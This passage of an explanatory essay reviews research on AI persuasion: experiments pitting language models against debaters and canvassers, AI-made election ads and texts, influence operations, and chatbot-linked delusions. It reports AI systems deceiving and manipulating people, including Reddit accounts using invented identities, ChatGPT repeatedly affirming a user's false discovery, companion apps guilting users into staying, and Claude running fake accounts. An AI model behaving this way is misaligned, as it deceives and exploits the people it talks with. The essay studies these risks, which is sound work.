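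Nearly half of the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In its second experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a human campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. But the chatbot wrote a median of only 281 words per conversation. In the later experiments where AI was more persuasive than humans, it wrote about that many words in each reply.

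### What makes a model more persuasive

The most detailed evidence on how to improve a persuasive AI comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, and varied the model's size, training and instructions as well as what it knew about the person. Conversation itself helped a great deal. GPT-4o moved people 41% further by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message. The other changes had these average effects:

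| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The program in the second and third rows is called a reward model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar.

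Training not explicitly aimed at persuasion mattered even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' curve predicted from 100 times as much computing power. Someone who plotted persuasiveness only against size would see slow progress and might mistake it for an approaching plateau.

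It isn't settled which kind of training works best. In the study of 19 models, training a model to imitate successful conversations produced no clear gain. By contrast, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a small model to imitate persuasive written arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. These results call for caution because the experiment had only 835 participants and, contrary to the larger studies, GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text.

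Studies more consistently find that personal information adds little to persuasion. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were no more persuasive than its general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring. However, the models in these studies were given little more than people's age, politics and stated opinions, which is much less than a close friend would know. In a conversation, even a model given no personal information can respond to what the person writes, so comparing it with a model that has such information may understate how much tailoring helps.

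When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the conditions they tested.

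Lying doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took part in the research, and its *How do AI models persuade?* offers another explanation: a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

### Voters in three countries

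People have usually thought more about who should be president than about an obscure policy, so their choice of candidate might be harder to change. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a test of this that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 American election, they had more than 2,300 people chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, although a member of the team put this effect at 2.3 points in Polskie Radio's *AI chatbots found to influence voters more than traditional ads* (2025).

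The effects were larger in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the AI moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Facts were again important, since stopping the AI from using them reduced its effect by more than half in Canada and, as Polskie Radio reports, by 78% in Poland.

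Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in opinion came among 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, a question they had probably considered less than the others. The same kind of AI was several times as persuasive on one question as on another, so a small effect can reflect firm opinions rather than the limit of the persuader's skill.

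The pro-Harris AI had about four times the effect of video advertisements that other researchers tested in earlier elections. But someone typing replies to a chatbot is much more attentive than someone watching an advertisement. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a good campaigner would have done as well in the same conversation.

### Five groups of human persuaders

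The strongest test against skilled humans is the work on British policy by Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. A website matched each arriving participant with an AI or a human persuader and did not reveal which. The AIs included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to provide information, the best strategy from the earlier study. In the first three studies, the persuaders tried to change opinions on ten policies:

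| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift beyond a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week early | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

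The tournament began with 1,154 members of the public and ran for four rounds. Only about the best tenth went on to face the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policies, picking positions they expected to argue well. Every group except the random members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

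AI beat all five groups, and it led on each of the ten policies. It led the debaters by 4.6 points before they were coached (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The most persuasive human, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9.

The figures for individual debaters are imprecise, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first study. If people's final ratings varied with a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, an average over 18 conversations would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers therefore moved each estimate towards the average for that debater's group, which makes the best performers look less exceptional. They also checked the 318 unadjusted estimates. Only three were significantly above the AI's score by the usual standard, and chance alone could have produced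 about 16. The study found no good evidence of a human who persuades better than the AI, though one could exist.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying machines that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance to learn from the AI. A coaching tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. They could also talk with the AI and read its instructions.

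The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The gap between them and the AI narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters' first attempt with AI conversations from the same study, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI conversations from all three.)

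The researchers then limited the AI's throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers in a given time. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the AI had to write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the true difference was probably no more than about 1.7 points in either direction.

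This tie slightly favours the AI, because the limits applied to each message and not to the whole conversation. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Multiplying by the average message length gives about 350 words from the AI and 280 from a debater. With equal numbers of words, the debaters might have done a little better. But people could leave after two turns, so some of the extra turns may reflect the AI's ability to hold their interest.

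### The number of claims

The limits reduced the AI's output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims could account for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer significant. People also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

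But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five, yet they did as well as a slowed AI that made 12. Each claim may persuade more when a human makes it, perhaps because humans choose their claims better or explain them more clearly. Slowing the AI also changed more than the number of claims, since people had to wait a minute and a half for each short reply.

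The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. How much of a persuader's information was wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This counts against Mercier's confidence in epistemic vigilance, at least when people face dozens of claims about a policy and have little reason to check them.

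The researchers suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. Alternatively, most claims may have no effect on a given person, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

If only the right claim matters, a more intelligent persuader that knew which one to use could persuade someone with a short message. If people instead respond to the number of claims, understanding the individual would help much less. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

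### Donations

The fourth study measured donations, because people can change an opinion on a survey without spending any money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

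Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. They did not reuse the strategy that had worked best for changing opinions, because it had won the fewest signatures in their petition experiments.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, just over three times as much (an earlier version of the paper put the ratio at slightly under three). The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. People also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers, which is some evidence against the idea that humans will keep an advantage in warmth. But £1 is a very small sum, and the canvassers were probably not used to typing to strangers.

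### Months later

Some earlier studies contacted people again after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from all four of their studies. About two-thirds of those who had discussed policies replied, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

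About four and a half months after the conversation, people received another £1 and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

Most of the loss seems to come early. If an effect shrank each month to 40% of its size the month before, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained. This comparison combines different experiments, so it is only a rough guide to how changes in opinion fade.

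The small effect that remains suggests that people were not moving the slider only to please the researchers, because they would then be unlikely to give a similar answer ten months later. It also suggests that the AI did not simply overwhelm people with text before they could think. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

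### A low ceiling for humans

Human persuaders in the same group differed little, with an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.7 points between individuals. The gap between a random member of the public and a coached champion was 5 points. The AI moved people by nearly 14 points, although someone who had studied only the humans could reasonably have concluded that nobody can move people much more than 10 points in a short conversation.

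The best human performance is therefore not the upper limit on persuasion in this task. But the AI's lead coincided with its greater throughput, and the experiments showed no clear sign that it understood people better. The AI has surpassed the best humans tested if a persuader's ability includes how fast it can recall facts and write them down, but it has only matched them at knowing what to say to a particular person in 50 words.

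The AI's tie with humans when slowed to human speed is also weak evidence that persuasive skill cannot exceed the human level. The slowed AI was still following instructions to provide information, which may be a poor strategy for short messages, and it had not been trained to persuade in so few words. In the earlier study, using a reward model to choose better replies made some models more persuasive, although commercial models gained little.

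The AI's advantage from writing more text must eventually stop growing, because people's reading speed is limited. At 294 words per reply and 6.5 turns, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, already more than half of what a person could read in that time.

The results also allow a rough estimate of the effect of adding more words. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, filling all the reading time would add only about two more points. A much larger effect would need longer or repeated conversations, better-chosen claims, or another method.

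### Interests, relationships and speech

These experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because no participant had much to lose by being persuaded. The participants had also agreed to talk for pay, and most did not know what their partner wanted beyond the conversation. Suspicion can make an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when those people thought it was politically biased.

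The persuaders and their targets were strangers. A doctor or an old friend can draw on trust built over years, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead might not extend to people the audience already knows. They also did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. Debating champions are experts at argument, but closing large deals or holding a coalition together may take quite different skills. The experiments also did not test whether an AI could build trust over many conversations.

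All the conversations were in text, which may have put the humans at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. The debaters wrote 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. In a spoken conversation they could deliver more than four times as many, while the AI would have to slow down enough for a listener to follow. If the AI leads because it produces words faster, most of its lead should disappear in speech.

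## Persuasion by AI outside experiments

The people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Outside experiments, a persuader has to find people who will listen, and then compete with their friends, the news and rival campaigns. So far AI has had no visible effect on the result of an election. Signs of influence are clearer among people who choose to talk to chatbots, although in most of those cases nobody was trying to persuade them.

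### What human campaigns achieve

Campaigns run by people rarely have a visible effect either. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

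Campaigns can still get more of their supporters to vote, as the canvassers in New Haven did. Changing whom people vote for is harder, because most voters lean towards a party and the ballot paper shows which candidate belongs to it. Messages a few months before an election changed some people's preferences, but the effect wore off by Election Day, according to a Mother Jones summary of the research.

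An average effect of zero can hide groups of people who are easier to persuade. Working America, an organisation linked to trade unions, ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers. These voters stayed persuadable until Election Day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls, experience and intuition. An AI that can cheaply hold thousands of conversations could run many more such experiments.

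Broockman and Kalla had more success with a method called deep canvassing, in which the canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with the voter. In a 2016 study in Miami, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they published three more experiments, with 6,869 voters, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the first, canvassers who used only arguments had no effect, while those who also exchanged stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The change was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would be about two points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 25.

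AI has so far persuaded people better with facts than with stories. In the study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use deep canvassing, which relies on sharing personal stories, did worse than models told only to be persuasive. Perhaps a personal story means little from a machine, or perhaps the method needs a human canvasser who is physically present.

These results make elections a poor test of whether AI persuades better than people do. If a canvasser's average effect on votes is close to zero, a machine twice as persuasive may also have an effect too small to notice.

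### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that AI has failed to persuade people in the real world, and his main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on ads made or altered with AI. Researchers had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 election cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

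The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that it identified AI use by looking for news reports, AI disclaimers and images that seemed artificial. The project therefore missed ads in which AI had left no obvious trace. If those ads were also the most convincing, the count overrepresents clumsy ones.

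Many of the ads were deliberately absurd. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding inside a Trojan horse with other politicians. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties describe the ads as forgettable or not decisive. One voter remembered thinking an ad was "so clearly fake" but could not recall what was in it. These accounts are impressions, and people can misjudge what has influenced them.

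Even a careful study of the ads would reveal little about how well AI persuades, because AI mostly supplied the pictures while campaign staff decided what the ads should argue. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, the ads also could not answer a viewer's objections. The main benefit of using AI was cheaper production. IBTimes UK quotes an ad maker's estimate that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. A New York University report cited in UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) suggests that such ads are more likely to mobilise supporters or raise money than to change votes.

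AI may also have helped campaigns in ways that viewers could not see, such as by informing what candidates said in speeches. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists used it to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion.

### What the polling error can show

Tadepalli considers the polls better evidence than the ads. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who used them most, and the polls would have missed part of it. Republicans should then have done better than their polls, but Democrats did better than theirs instead.

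The polling error is well documented. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compared polls with results in 27 races for governor and the Senate, and found that the polls understated the Democrats' margin by about four points on average. Pew thought it was far too early to identify the causes.

One problem with Tadepalli's inference is timing. Campaigns had spent $137 million of the $187 million by 11 October. A voter persuaded by an ad in September would have told a pollster in late October that she was voting Republican, so the polls would have counted her. Only persuasion after the polls, or among people they missed, could have made Republicans do better than expected.

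Mistakes about turnout could also explain most of the error. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), a pollster's analysis of its own data and other public polls, suggests that the people who answered surveys were fairly representative but that pollsters misjudged which of them would vote. Kamala Harris's 2024 supporters turned out at about 1.14 times the rate of Donald Trump's, but the pollster assumed a ratio of 1.06 in its final model. That mistake lowered its estimate of the Democrats' margin by about 3.5 points.

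Other pollsters seem to have made similar mistakes. In 25 of 32 cases where a late poll gave figures for both registered and likely voters, the likely-voter figure was more favourable to Republicans. In those 25 cases it missed the result by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the registered-voter figure. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg, interviewed in KJZZ's *How well did polls predict the blue wave?* (2026), also blamed new voters, whom pollsters find hard to identify in advance. She added that pollsters had made cautious adjustments because Democrats are more willing to answer surveys.

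Applied consistently, Tadepalli's reasoning would also suggest that AI-made ads backfired in the Senate races in Georgia and Texas. Republicans had run prominent AI-made ads against the Democratic candidates in both states, and the polls underestimated the Democrats by nine or ten points. But both were important races with heavy campaigning of every kind, so there is little reason to single out the ads.

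The AI-made ads that researchers identified also made up less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, forecast in 2025 for the election cycle. If these ads had moved the national vote by half a point, nobody could have detected the effect in an election where the final result differed from the polls by several points.

### Chatbots that text voters

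AI-written text messages are much closer to the experiments, because voters can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the source of Tadepalli's figures, describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot, equal to 1.7% of the texts sent. The share of recipients who replied was higher if some people received several texts.

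Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. This figure comes from Marty Santalucia rather than Parsi's campaign. His firm, Vector Political, sells AI texting to Democrats, and the figure describes people who reply to its chatbots in general. An hour of texting can also include long gaps between messages. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Santalucia gives the same percentages for people who exchange at least ten texts.

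Santalucia also told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. Yet his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. Many responses may have been a single word, such as a request to stop. By the time CBS News spoke to him, the firm had sent more than three million texts and had 35,000 conversations.

Low response rates limit how much a chatbot's persuasive skill can matter. Suppose a chatbot texts 23,000 people on behalf of a candidate, 400 of them talk to it, and it changes the votes of 10% of those 400. It gains 40 votes, or fewer than two for every 1,000 people it texted. Even if it won over all 400, it would leave more than 98% of the people it texted unmoved. Many of the 400 may also have already supported the candidate.

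Neither source measured whether the chatbots changed anyone's vote. A campaign could find out by randomly choosing which voters to text and then surveying everyone, including those who never replied.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks the experiments measure the easy part of persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly argues that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their beliefs very strongly and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

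An AI phone campaign failed in the 2024 election because few people stayed on the line long enough to hear its case. Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, Diemer said that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer.

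AI can talk to voters for almost nothing, but a campaign still has to pay to reach them, which also limits the saving. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If a campaign spends $60 to get enough people's attention to win one vote, and another $40 on staff to talk to them, replacing the staff with a free and equally persuasive AI cuts the cost only from $100 to $60.

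The difficulty of getting people's attention mostly affects persuaders who approach strangers. By October 2025 about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and they started those conversations themselves. A company that wanted its chatbot to favour a candidate would already have its users' attention, although it would lose much of their trust if they found out.

### Covert influence operations

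Governments that spread propaganda through fake accounts have strong reasons to use AI and few scruples about how they use it. OpenAI has reported on such propaganda operations since May 2024. The first report covered five, and Tadepalli points out that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spreads. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

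Later reports describe more ambitious operations but few clear successes. In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that had placed articles critical of the United States in Latin American newspapers, sometimes as paid content. Two months later Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts. Claude wrote their comments and decided which posts they should like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

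AI companies can report only what they detect, and they cannot monitor a model that a government runs on its own computers. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

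The Breakout Scale also measures reach rather than persuasion. A post that a million people read without being persuaded scores higher than a private conversation that changes one official's mind. Tadepalli says he sees many bot accounts on social media and no sign that they persuade anyone, but he would mainly notice the unconvincing ones, since a convincing fake account looks like an ordinary person.

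### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI can pass unnoticed in a community devoted to argument. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so the researchers could measure success by counting deltas.

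An unpublished draft reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. According to Linch, this put the AI at the 98th percentile of real users. One version of the AI guessed each person's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts, but it did barely better than a version that saw only the post it was answering. This agrees with the laboratory finding that personal details add little to persuasion.

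The AI accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a victim of rape, another a trauma counsellor, and a third a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers had falsely told the model that the forum's users had consented to take part.

The forum's moderators, who ban undisclosed AI comments, found out in 2025 and complained that the researchers had manipulated people who came for honest discussion, sometimes about painful subjects. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish, so the results never went through peer review.

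The percentile is also hard to interpret. Most people on the forum write comments for fun and may not try very hard, so beating 98% of them is different from beating skilled persuaders. People who post there have asked for counterarguments, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. The researchers didn't compare the AI with people who were free to invent an identity, so the results can't show how much of its success came from lying and how much from arguing well.

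Linch sees the lying as a reason to take the result more seriously, since an AI trying to seize power would not follow research ethics either. In an OpenAI test where contractors rated arguments in the style of the same forum, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts' 98th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations higher on a bell curve. Linch suggests that ordinary tests may underestimate what a model can do. But the gap is only a rough guide, because the two tests measured success differently and the Zurich accounts had advantages besides lying.

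### Ability or opportunity

Linch weighed this kind of evidence for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, before the midterms, and concluded that AI was somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. The experiments suggested a higher level. Besides the results against debaters and canvassers, Linch cited a study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. But AI's apparent effects in the world were much smaller than Linch would expect from a professional persuader, and Linch gave them more weight, with moderate uncertainty.

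Whether this is reasonable depends partly on what persuasive ability includes. Linch's broad definition includes capturing attention, so a chatbot that almost nobody answers is a poor persuader, however well it argues. If persuasive ability means only changing someone's mind once they are listening, low response rates are no evidence of weakness.

Real-world effects also depend on how people use a technology. Many campaigns in 2026 were still experimenting with AI, and their chatbots often had to stick to approved material. Small effects under these conditions would be a poor measure of AI's ability to persuade. But campaigns and governments have strong reasons to find methods that work, so if they still see little benefit after several more years of trying, that will be much better evidence of a weakness in AI itself.

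### Delusions

Some of the largest changes in belief have come from conversations in which nobody set out to persuade. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it. He became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him that it was.

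Brooks had no history of serious mental illness, according to the *New York Times*, which examined the conversation. He began to recover when he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him his discovery was almost certainly not real. In the study of Unification Church workshops, ties to outsiders seem to have kept people from joining, and an outside opinion may have protected Brooks in a similar way.

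Cases like this show that a chatbot can help produce an extreme belief, but not how often this happens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were already ill. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people worldwide, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots are causing psychosis.

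In 2025 Scott Alexander surveyed more than 4,000 readers of his blog about people they knew well. From their answers, he estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people developed a psychosis linked to chatbots each year. The lower figure covers only people with no obvious earlier risk. His readers are not typical, and they had to judge other people's mental health, so the true rate could be quite different.

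In a study published in January 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an automated system to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude had confirmed a doubtful belief. They could not see whether users believed or acted on what Claude told them. Users rated these conversations more highly than average, so training a model to please people could make the problem worse.

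In these cases the chatbot usually encouraged an idea the user had brought to it. Leading someone to a belief the persuader has chosen is harder, because the persuader can't just agree with whatever the person says.

### Attachment

A chatbot can also gain influence because people care about it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. The protests did not depend on GPT-4o planning them or asking for help.

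OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to spend with it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

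Some people tell a chatbot things they have kept from everyone else. Santalucia told CBS News about a woman who texted with one of his firm's chatbots, which identified itself at the start as a "digital assistant". After 30 to 45 minutes she was writing about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone. The story comes from someone who sells the service, and we don't know whether her vote changed. But a persuader who knows something so personal has far more information to use than the age and politics that researchers gave their models.

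Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, already use emotional pressure to change what people do. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how six of these apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies discouraged the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Many stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the more forceful replies made people more likely to want to quit the app. Staying for a few more messages is a much smaller concession than changing a vote or giving up one's savings.

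## Whether a limit on skill is a limit on influence

Influence depends not only on how well each conversation goes, but also on how many people a persuader reaches, how often it reaches them and what else they hear. A companion app that gets each user to stay for only a few more messages can take up millions of hours if enough people use it. So even if the argument's first premise is true, and no persuader can do much better than the best human in one conversation, an AI might still have far more influence than any human.

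### Moving a whole population

In the experiments on British policy, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained 5 to 10 months later. If a persuader holds one such conversation with a share s of a population, and each leaves a lasting shift of e points, average opinion moves by:

D = s × e

To move the average by 1 point, the persuader must talk to a share s = 1 / 1.9, or about 53%, of the population. In a country with 50 million adults, that means about 26 million conversations, which would take 6.1 million hours. If each human persuader can spend 1,600 hours a year in conversation, finishing in a year would take about 3,800 of them. An AI that could talk to a million people at once would need about six hours, if people were willing to talk.

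Reaching more people can't make up for an effect that fades to nothing, though. Even if the remaining 0.4 points of the human persuaders' effect were real, one conversation with every adult in the country would move the average by less than half a point. Since the AI did no better than the debaters at human speed, a persuader limited to that speed might need far more than 53%.

Repetition and timing could make the task much easier. Nobody in these experiments had repeated conversations with the AI, but some simple assumptions give an idea of the range:

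| Assumption | Shift per person | Share of population needed |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, months before the decision | 1.9 | 53% |
| Two conversations, the second adding half as much | 2.85 | 35% |
| A conversation every month | 5.2 | 19% |
| One conversation just before the decision | 12.9 | 8% |

The monthly figure assumes that each conversation only restores the original 12.9-point effect, and that 40% of it remains by the next one, roughly as in the earlier experiment with GPT-4o. In practice people might get bored or suspicious. The last row matters for elections and emergencies, where a persuader needs people to agree on a particular day and may not care what they think a year later.

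A persuader has to reach more people when a rival is persuading them the other way. Suppose the rival holds equally effective conversations with 30% of the population, and the effects subtract. Reaching 53% now moves the average by only 0.4 points, and moving it a full point takes 83%. Once the rival has talked with more than 47%, even one conversation with everybody wouldn't gain the first persuader a full point.

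Low response rates are a bigger obstacle. If a campaign texts everyone and 1.7% talk to its chatbot, the rate in the West Virginia campaign, the average moves by about 0.03 points. If every text had the same independent 1.7% chance of starting a conversation, the campaign would have to text each person more than 40 times before 53% had talked to the chatbot, and most people would block the number long before that.

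A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have this problem. If 30% of adults discussed a policy with the same chatbot every month, the monthly figure would imply a shift of about 1.5 points. But someone who has asked for a recipe is unlikely to put up with 14 minutes on housing policy, so the company would have to be subtler than the AIs in the experiments, and might be less effective.

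Attitude points also don't translate directly into votes. If opinions on a question are spread evenly from 0 to 100, moving 53% of people by 1.9 points takes about 1% of the population across the midpoint. If most people are near the two ends, far fewer cross. Those who cross have changed their minds about one policy, and may still vote for the same party or stay at home. But even a tiny effect can matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

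### Many copies of one persuader

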